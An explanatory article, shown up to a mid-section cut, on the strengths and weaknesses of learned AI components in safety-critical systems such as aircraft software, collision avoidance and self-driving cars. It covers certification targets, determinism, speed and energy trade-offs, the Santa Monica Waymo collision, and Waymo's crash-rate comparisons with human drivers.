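# Strengths and weaknesses of AI in driving and other safety-critical systems

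## What do safety engineers require of a system, and why do learned components fit badly?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause grave damage. Examples include a car's anti-lock brakes and the flight control computers that move an airliner's control surfaces. A radiation therapy machine that delivers the wrong dose can kill a patient, and a chemical plant whose control system fails can poison a town. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, includes all four in a long list of such systems.

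Engineers have become very good at building safety-critical systems. At 2022 accident rates, a person who took one commercial jet flight every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. For most of their history, these systems ran software that followed rules people had written. Deep learning, which spread quickly after 2012, added another way to make software. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and it is usually a neural network. Learned components now steer cars and help to read medical scans, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image. But they also undermine many of the methods engineers used to convince themselves and regulators that older systems were safe.

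### Conventional assurance

The National Academies define risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe if its risk is below the level that society tolerates for its use. Engineers therefore start by listing the harms that the system could cause. They estimate the severity and probability of each, and set a risk target for every subsystem. They also specify the operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in standards), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is approved to work. All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

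Safety engineers specify what software must do in written requirements. A hypothetical requirement for anti-lock brakes is that if a wheel turns much more slowly than the car's speed implies, the software must release the pressure on that brake within ten milliseconds. Under DO-178C, the main guidance document for aircraft software, engineers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results, as Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. They must also trace each line of code back to a requirement, so that no line is there without a reason.

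The program gives the same answer every time an engineer feeds in the same recorded wheel speed, so a fault that shows up in one test will show up again until somebody repairs it. The ten-millisecond limit also requires timing determinism, meaning that the output always arrives within a known time.

Safety engineers have never relied on testing alone. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe, says that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex, interconnected systems because nobody can identify or test all their states. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned search for mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation that is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. This search requires people who can read the design and explain what each part is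 for.

### Failure-rate targets

The FAA ties the probability it will accept to the severity of the failure:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

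The bottom row is the well-known target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Its origin is rougher than the number suggests. In the 1960s the British regulators who were certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a budget of one in ten million for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard turned out to be impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

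10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target therefore applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA says it is not a goal for accident rates, and separately requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe. The agency has kept the figure because aircraft that meet it and follow the accompanying design rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

Other industries use similar scales, with safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4 for industrial plant and an automotive version from ASIL A to ASIL D. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) puts the most demanding industrial and aviation levels at around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years of operation.

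### Training and freezing a network

A neural network is a long calculation, much of it multiplication and addition, whose constants, called parameters, come from data. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a small driving network from 1989. Its inputs were a 30-by-32 camera image, an 8-by-32 laser range image and one feedback signal, which passed through 29 intermediate units to 46 outputs that encoded how sharply to turn. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, ALVINN had about 36,600 parameters. Modern networks have millions or billions. One run of a trained network from input to output is called a forward pass.

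Training sets the parameters. A program runs a forward pass on an example, such as an image in which people have marked every traffic cone, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the output is from the marks. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over all the examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss would not guarantee the same result on new images.

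At some point the engineers stop, fix the parameters and install the network. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* has a name for the frozen product, "learned AI", and keeps it apart from "learning AI", which goes on adapting in service and needs different methods of assurance. Freezing does not end development. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a cycle in which engineers extract data from the fleet's driving, retrain the models and validate the new version before release, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes. (The usual measure of such experience is rider-only miles, meaning miles that an automated vehicle drives with no human driver on board.)

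Neural networks are hard for safety engineers to trace. The code that runs a network is ordinary software that anyone can trace and test, but the parameters determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can point to the ones that implement "do not enter a closed lane". Durand and colleagues give several reasons. A network may have millions of parameters, and different subsets become active for different inputs. Their values come from examples rather than physics or a requirement, so an engineer who wants to trace a parameter has to trace the training data instead. The network's intermediate results also often mean nothing to a human reader. The FAA concludes on its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning that assurance here "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

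Durand and colleagues propose to certify a network without trying to interpret it. They would measure how often it fails across its operating domain, as engineers do for a piece of hardware. This is a reasonable way around the tracing problem, but certification then depends entirely on the failure rate, where networks look weak. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a network names the object in a photograph, 5 per cent error counts as excellent. The National Academies compare that with critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and judge the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

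The 5 per cent error rate and the safety target are not directly comparable, because the first counts wrong answers per photograph and the second counts dangerous failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and if the network misses a cone in one image, it usually detects it in the next. Designers can also set a looser target for the network than for the whole aircraft or car. In an illustrative hazard analysis for automated landing, Durand and colleagues allow a wrong pitch angle once in a billion approaches but a missed runway once in ten thousand, because conventional systems limit and check the vision network's output. One in ten thousand is still a hard target, but engineers can test whether a network meets it.

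### Modules and end-to-end models

Designs differ in how much of the system depends on one network. The classical self-driving car uses a chain of modules. Suppose it approaches a lane that a road crew has coned off. The localisation module locates the car on its map. Perception turns camera, laser and radar data into a list of objects, here eleven cones and a van in the next lane. Prediction forecasts where the van will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path into the gap behind it, and control turns the wheel.

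This arrangement simplifies debugging and lets engineers replace one module at a time, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes. After a crash, they can check whether the list of objects included the cones. They can also write a requirement for each module, such as "detect a cone at 80 metres", and test that module on its own.

The weakness lies in what passes between the modules. Kapse observes that a perception module typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. Correct labels on eleven cones, for example, don't indicate that the lane is closed. Kapse also notes that a mistake early in the chain spreads to later modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that engineers often tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

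An end-to-end model removes these hand-overs by using one network, or a jointly trained set of networks, to map sensor data directly to driving commands or a planned path. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla moved its highway driving from hand-written commands to such a network at the end of September 2024, after doing the same for city streets earlier that year. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote on X that training corrections flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. The whole chain therefore learns what matters for driving. However, a purely end-to-end model produces no list of cones for anyone to inspect.

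Waymo, which has a competing product to defend, rejects that version as a black box. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that is also trained end to end, but that produces explicit objects and road features along the way so that other software can check them. A separate layer then examines each path the model proposes. This layer is a monitor, a component that checks whether a learned component's output can be trusted. If the monitor rejects the output, a fallback takes over, which is a simpler behaviour or system such as braking to a stop.

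An Understanding AI article argues, as its title puts it, that "Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think". Guan and colleagues similarly say that, in research, most current "end-to-end" systems keep intermediate structure and differ from modular ones mainly in training all of it towards the final driving plan. For assurance, then, whether a design is called modular or end-to-end matters less than whether engineers can still find points inside it to specify and test.

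### Three complaints called "non-determinism"

Critics of learned components often call them non-deterministic. Strictly, a process is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) defines the term this way. In practice, people use it for at least three separate complaints.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same trained system, given the same input, produces the same output each time. A frozen network has this property in principle, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats it as a fixed mathematical function. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that a design that draws random numbers while it runs loses the property. Some computing hardware can also disturb it. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that a network with memory can respond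 differently to the same image at two moments because its internal state has changed. Such a network is still deterministic if the state counts as part of the input, but a test engineer has to record the state to repeat the test.

Another complaint concerns retraining reproducibility, meaning that a system behaves the same way after its model is retrained or updated. Training usually involves randomness, such as in the parameters' starting values, so the same data can produce a different network. As early as 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* pointed out that parts of an old safety assessment may therefore not apply to the new model.

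The remaining complaint is that nobody can predict what the system will do with inputs unlike its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Freezing the network does not help with this, because its outputs are unpredictable wherever the training data were sparse.

The example of the coned-off lane shows how independent these are. A car is driving in the right-hand lane. Cones close the lane 80 metres ahead, so the car should move left.

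Suppose first that the car's planner picks among candidate paths partly at random. Engineers replay one recording of the approach a hundred times. The car starts to merge at 60 metres in ninety replays and at 40 metres in the other ten. Every retrained version shows the same split, and the car always slows down and stops in unfamiliar scenes. But the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next.

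If the randomness is removed, all hundred replays show a merge at 60 metres, and strange scenes still end in a gentle stop. The engineers then add some motorway data and retrain the system, and the new version merges at 35 metres in all hundred replays. Although each version gives the same result every time, the evidence gathered on the old one no longer applies to the car on the road.

A rival's car is more consistent. It behaves identically in every replay, and training its network five times produces five networks that all make the car merge at 60 metres. One night, a road crew runs out of cones and closes the lane with toolboxes and a strip of tape. The training data contained nothing like this, and the car drives through the tape. It would do the same in every replay, and with any of the other four networks.

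Determinism lets engineers reproduce a fault, study it and check the repair, but it doesn't make a system's output correct. If a fleet of deterministic cars runs identical software, every car will make the same mistake when it encounters the same scene.

The guarantee is also limited to identical inputs. Outside the laboratory, the light changes and dust settles on the lens, so no two approaches to the cones give the same image. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* warns that tiny changes in the input can produce abrupt changes in the output. A network that is repeatable on the test bench can therefore still look erratic on the road.

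Driving makes this worse because it is a closed loop, in which each output changes the next input. Steering, for example, changes what the camera sees. If a car drifts slightly from the path a human driver would take, its camera gets a view that is rare in recordings of human driving. The network is then more likely to err again, and Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. So a difference of a few centimetres between two runs can eventually put the car in an unfamiliar situation.

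## How fast and how energy-efficient are learned systems?

In a closed loop, a correct output that arrives late can do as much damage as a wrong one, because the car has moved in the meantime. Speed is the clearest advantage of learned components. A trained network can often produce in a millisecond an output that takes a conventional algorithm a tenth of a second. How much this helps depends on how slow the other parts of the system are. The case that learned systems save energy is much weaker.

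### Fixed arithmetic instead of a search

Engineers often use model predictive control to run a fast machine close to its limits. At every step, the controller uses equations for how the machine moves to compute the sequence of commands that should give the best result over the next second or two. It sends the first command, then repeats the calculation from the machine's new state. A solver finds each sequence by improving an initial guess until further changes make almost no difference. Some situations need many more rounds of improvement than others. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that the solving time may have no upper bound, particularly when the problem includes randomness or either-or choices.

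A forward pass has no such loop. At each layer, the computer multiplies the inputs by stored parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. Take a network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 45 units each and five outputs. One forward pass needs

5 × 45 + 5 × (45 × 45) + 45 × 5 = 10,575 multiplications,

and it needs exactly that many for an easy input and for a hard one. Engineers can therefore work out the evaluation time in advance, as *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) notes, although other work on the same processor can still delay a result. The controller in that paper steers a kite from a microcontroller. The network and the software that estimates the kite's state fit in 67 kilobytes, and together they take at most 63 milliseconds per step.

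Engineers usually build such a controller by imitation. They run the slow solver offline on many situations, record its commands, and train a network to reproduce them. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a Furuta pendulum, a free-swinging rod on the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to swing the rod upright and balance it there by moving only the arm. The solver plans 60 steps ahead and looks for the quickest way to get the rod upright.

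| Controller | Mean time per command | Slowest | Highest reliable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 114 ms | 733 ms | 1.4 per second |
| Network on an ordinary processor | 4.8 ms | 10.6 ms | 95 per second |
| Network on a graphics processor | 0.41 ms | 1.0 ms | 1,000 per second |

The slowest time matters most here because the rod keeps falling while the solver runs. By that measure, the network on the graphics processor is over 700 times faster.

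The network also performed almost as well as the solver. From 1,000 random starting positions in simulation, the solver got the rod upright 95.8 per cent of the time and the network 95.7 per cent. The network took longer, with a median of 1.62 seconds against the solver's 1.35. But this comparison favours the solver. The simulated pendulum moves in steps of 0.03 seconds and the solver needs 0.114 seconds on average, so the simulation must have paused while the solver worked, and a real pendulum would have fallen in that time. On the hardware, the network sent 250 commands a second and swung the rod up along almost the same path as in simulation, with some jitter near the top.

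The work moves to the training stage. De Baecke and colleagues gathered about 1.2 million data points from the solver over 1,441 rounds of training. If the pendulum is given a heavier rod, an engineer can change one number in the solver's equations, but a network needs new data and retraining. The team got around this with a small conventional controller that corrects the network's commands when the pendulum moves differently from the model. They also added a filter that alters any command that would break a limit, because imitating the solver doesn't guarantee that the network will respect the solver's limits.

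How much time imitation saves depends mostly on how slow the solver was. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) describes a small balancing robot whose on-board network takes under 300 microseconds, while the solver it imitates takes several hundred milliseconds on a desktop computer. By contrast, *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) reports 5.3 microseconds for a network that regulates voltage and 7.2 microseconds for the algorithm it imitates, a saving of about 26 per cent. The network is still useful in that case because engineers can train it on a finer-grained version of the algorithm that would be too slow to run in real time.

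### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

The best-known example in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where the initial problem was a shortage of memory. The system's inputs are the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, both aircraft's speeds, the intruder's heading, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For every combination of inputs, a table holds a score for each of five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the option with the best score.

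Designers of an aircraft collision avoidance system computed its scores in advance, and the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing the table by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB, while certified aircraft computers could comfortably hold only about 120 MB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) instead trained a network to reproduce the scores, using roughly 600,000 parameters that took up 2.4 MB.

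This first network was 50 times slower than the table, because it replaced a lookup, which takes very little computation, rather than a slow solver. One pass took only 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but aircraft computers are slower, and with 30 intruders nearby the system might need hundreds of passes within a second. The team therefore split the problem among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to lost separation. Each has the layer sizes in the multiplication example above, and only one runs for any given state. The split cut the running time to 0.97 times the table's.

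The next question was whether the smaller networks still gave safe advice. Julian and colleagues simulated ten million encounters:

| Measure | Table | First set of 45 networks | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Advice that reverses direction | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Alerts interrupted by an early all-clear | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

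The first set of networks raised the collision risk by a quarter. This was partly because of a sudden jump in the table's scores, which a network represents badly because its output varies continuously. The team removed the jump from the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula. They also trained the networks on the table's advice as it stood after the designers' final adjustments. These changes brought the collision risk slightly below the table's, though the difference is too small to treat as an improvement.

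A later comparison, in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It checked the advice of five networks from a widely used public set against the table, state by state. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of states where its entry was no action, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where its entry was a turn. Because most states need no action, a high average can hide poor agreement in the states that require a turn.

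The 30 to 43 per cent figure measures disagreement with the table, not failure to avoid a collision. A weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a disagreement but may still avoid the collision, and the simulations suggest that many of the differences are harmless. Even so, the networks cannot be treated as a copy of the table. One remedy is to keep pieces of the table for the states where the networks are unreliable, but Boniol and colleagues put the total size for one of the five sub-tables at 65 MB or more.

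Their own alternative, a binary decision diagram, involves no learning. It turns the table into a chain of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the input and stores identical branches only once. It reproduces the table's advice exactly in 1.8 to 2.8 MB per sub-table, or about 12 MB for all five. On a desktop computer it took 0.45 microseconds on average, against 1.6 for a network and 123 for the table. On a small embedded board the gap was wider, at 7 microseconds against 514. The diagram keeps only the chosen advice, not the scores, so unlike the networks it can't yet handle several intruders at once. Still, a network should be judged against the best conventional compression available, and this one does worse for single intruders.

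### Reaction time and stopping distance

At 40 mph a car covers about 1.8 metres every tenth of a second. The table below assumes that an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead and that the brakes, once they engage, slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result at 35 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
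| 1.5 s (slow human) | 26.8 m | 49.7 m | Hits at 32 mph |
| 0.7 s (quick human) | 12.5 m | 35.4 m | Hits at 5 mph |
| 0.3 s (machine) | 5.4 m | 28.2 m | Stops about 7 m short |

Reaction time has little effect on stopping distance in some cases but decides the outcome in others. The machine's advantage also depends heavily on which human driver it is compared with. A common rule of thumb in crash reconstruction puts human reaction time at 1.5 seconds, whereas *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a simulator study in which drivers took 0.7 seconds on average to recognise an obstacle and start to steer. Drivers in a simulator are probably more alert than people driving home from work. The machine's advantage over a driver looking at a phone would be larger than any shown in the table.

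The forward pass takes up very little of the machine's 0.3 seconds. The rest is spent capturing camera images, confirming over several of them that the object is real, choosing a response and building up pressure in the brakes. The pendulum network needed 4.8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and a car at 40 mph travels less than 9 centimetres in that time. Making a network of that size ten times faster would shorten the stopping distance by about 8 centimetres.

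### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the collision in a preliminary report in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

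Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the human-driven car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy at impact. With the same hard braking as in the table above, starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner would account for that difference in impact speed.

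For such comparisons, Waymo uses a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that NIEON's response times come from data on human drivers who were looking at the road, and that it responds faster when a danger develops faster. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that NIEON increases its braking force steadily to a maximum. NIEON is a demanding benchmark for reactions because real drivers are sometimes drunk or distracted.

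But the test starts only when the danger becomes visible. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes this his main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that a careful driver would already have slowed down at the sight of a school drop-off, where a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

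A simple calculation supports him. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph between braking and contact, so the square fell by 289 − 36 = 253. If the car had started to brake at the same spot from 15 mph, whose square is 225, it would have stopped before it reached the girl. Fifteen was the limit in the neighbouring part of the school zone, which ended about 40 feet before the crash site. This is only a rough guide, because real brakes don't engage instantly and the encounter would have unfolded differently at another speed. But it suggests that a little more caution beforehand could have prevented the collision, which the car's very fast reaction did not.

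The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the time of day and the children nearby, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The investigation includes speed limits and the car's response after the impact. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has confirmed Waymo's comparison. The NTSB account gives no impact speed and leaves the cause open, and the public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA shows the questions with the answers removed. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome.

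### Racing drones against human champions

Drone racing tests speed more directly, because little else counts towards winning. Pilots steer small drones through a series of gates, watching through an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) introduces Swift, a drone whose control network learned by trial and error in simulation, with corrections from real flights. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its best time beat the best human time by about half a second. It needed about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots need about 220.

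Swift won in the researchers' own flight laboratory, on a track they controlled. In April 2025, TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, raced at a championship in Abu Dhabi where the organisers designed both the drone and the track. Using a single forward-facing camera, its drone beat 13 other autonomous drones and then three former world champions, reaching 95.8 km/h. Its network sends commands directly to the motors, without a conventional controller. The European Space Agency first developed such networks to imitate optimisers that were too slow to run on board a spacecraft, but the Delft team now trains them by trial and error.

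A human won the next championship, in January 2026. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes a best-of-nine final between the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from TII Racing, a team at an Abu Dhabi research institute. TII had the fastest autonomous drone at the event, according to the news agency Bernama. It flew a lap of 12.032 seconds in a separate speed contest, where the Delft team's best was 12.832. In the early heats of the final, Kim often let the drone lead, flew clean laps and waited for it to crash. With the score tied at four wins each, the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover.

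Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, told Khaleej Times that recovery was the difference between the two pilots. She also said that lighting absent from the training can disrupt the drone's camera, and that a nearby drone can disturb its sensors until it loses control. A demonstration earlier that day had shown this problem when four autonomous drones took off together. Two hit gates almost at once, one spiralled off course and one finished. None of this was a controlled experiment, but the 2026 final suggests that a faster pilot can lose to one who makes fewer mistakes and recovers from them.

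### Energy for computing in the car

A faster calculation usually uses less energy per command, but engineers tend to use the time saved to issue commands more often. The pendulum solver could issue 1.4 commands a second at 114 milliseconds each, which kept its processor busy about 16 per cent of the time. The network on an ordinary processor could issue 95 a second at 4.8 milliseconds each, which kept the processor busy 46 per cent of the time. The higher rate makes the controller far better but uses more computing in total.

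The share of a car's energy that goes to its computer depends on the computer's power and the car's speed. Suppose an on-board computer draws 1 kilowatt and the car averages 20 mph in a city. The computer then uses 1,000 watt-hours every 20 miles, or 50 watt-hours per mile. An efficient electric car uses about 250 watt-hours per mile to drive, so the computer adds a fifth and cuts the range of a 75 kWh battery from 300 miles to 250. At 60 mph the same computer adds only 17 watt-hours per mile, but in a traffic jam it adds much more.

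Many driving computers use far less than a kilowatt. Tesla said the one it introduced in 2019 uses 72 watts, or under 4 watt-hours per mile at 20 mph. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a 2025 computer for robots, uses between 40 and 130 watts. These figures exclude cameras, laser scanners and cooling, and a robotaxi also carries backup hardware.

Soumya Sudhakar, Vivienne Sze and Sertac Karaman of MIT estimated in *Data Centers on Wheels* (2023) that a billion automated vehicles, each driving for an hour a day with an 840-watt computer, would cause about as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres did at the time. The computers would use roughly 307 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. In more than 90 per cent of the scenarios, each computer had to stay below 1.2 kilowatts to keep the fleet's emissions under that level. The number of vehicles is an assumption, and a fleet of the same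 size with 100-watt computers would produce about an eighth as much. Emissions depend heavily on whether designers use better chips to save power or to run larger networks.

### Savings from learned control of cooling

The strongest evidence that learned systems save energy comes from machinery that uses much more power than the computer controlling it. Google's AI company DeepMind reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent. In 2018 it let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best one that met the safety limits. Savings began at about 12 per cent and reached about 30 per cent after nine months, as more data came in.

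These savings come from better predictions of a plant that is hard to describe in equations, and they also depend on how well people ran the plant before. The speed of a forward pass matters little, because a five-minute cycle would leave time for a slow solver. In a study published in 2022, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane tried learned control at two other commercial sites and achieved savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. Those figures are probably a better guide for an ordinary building than the headline figure of 40 per cent.

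### Large driving models

The newest driving systems are moving from small, quick networks to vision-language models, which take in camera images and produce a planned path along with text, such as a description of the scene and a reason for slowing down. Designers hope the general knowledge these models gain in training will help in rare situations. The models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another forward pass.

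A computer running a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read all 10 gigabytes from memory for every token. The Jetson AGX Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, so a token takes at least 37 milliseconds, and 40 tokens of reasoning take about 1.5 seconds. That is as long as the slow human reaction in the stopping-distance table, and a car at 40 mph would travel 27 metres in that time. Each token also needs around a million times as many multiplications as one run of a small ACAS Xu network.

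Better hardware removes much of the delay but uses more power. Nvidia reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in 2025 road tests of Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning. The model ran on a type of workstation graphics processor that can draw several hundred watts. Waymo's researchers listed heavy computing requirements among the main limits of EMMA, their 2024 driving model based on Google's Gemini. Developers commonly compromise by running a large model at most a few times a second to assess unusual scenes, while a smaller network runs continuously to control braking and steering.

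## How well does AI perform on the tasks it has learned?

Some AI systems now perform well enough on tasks that resemble their training data for researchers to compare them with people by counting injuries and missed cancers. The largest body of evidence is about a single robotaxi company, and the best-designed study is of breast screening.

### Interpolation between examples

Lane closures vary in appearance. The cones may be faded or leaning, and rain or a low sun changes the camera image. A programmer would have to foresee each variation, but a network handles most of them by interpolation, which estimates the answer for a new case from the answers to similar cases on either side of it.

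Estimating from examples works well between them but can fail badly beyond them. For instance, the braking a car needs to stop before an obstacle is the square of its speed divided by twice the distance. At 10 metres per second, that is 2.5 metres per second squared for an obstacle 20 metres away and about 1.67 for one 30 metres away. A program that has only these two examples, and not the formula, can draw a straight line between them and estimate 2.08 for an obstacle at 25 metres. The right answer is 2.0, so the estimate is 4 per cent too high. With examples at 22.5 and 27.5 metres, the error shrinks to 1 per cent. But if the program extends its first line to an obstacle 5 metres away, it estimates 3.75, while the car needs 10.

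A network does something similar with far more inputs, and with curves instead of straight lines. Comparing images pixel by pixel would not work, because moving a cone slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Training adjusts the network's layers until they respond to features that survive such changes, such as edges and striped cone shapes. Measured by those features, a leaning cone in the rain is close to cones in the training data, even if no training image matches it. The examples have to be varied as well as numerous, because a million pictures of clean cones in sunshine could still leave the rainy one outside the range of the training data.

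A large fleet helps supply that variety. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, reports that the company's cars drive millions of miles a week. At that scale, the fleet often encounters pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and other drivers running red lights. Engineers can add recordings of these events to the next round of training, which then benefits every car in the fleet.

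A network also does the same calculation at the end of a night as at the beginning, whereas people get tired and look away. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. In those hours they were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends, depending on the kind of crash and the place. Alcohol and darkness presumably contribute as well as fatigue. Waymo's cars had lower injury-crash rates than human drivers at every time of day and week the study examined.

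### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. They were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. That means about 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

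| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how Waymo calculates the benchmark.

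The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against a predicted 72, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against a predicted 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

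### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with state records of police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate, and estimates of how many miles people drove there. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

They then count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo divides its own crashes by the miles its own cars drove, so the fair comparison is with one crash per 100 miles. Using one crash per 200 miles would make these human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

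The next step corrects for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 reported crashes represent 100 actual ones, and the human rate rises by 47 per cent. This is the most debatable step, because the estimate is national, rests partly on a telephone survey and may not fit every city. Even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

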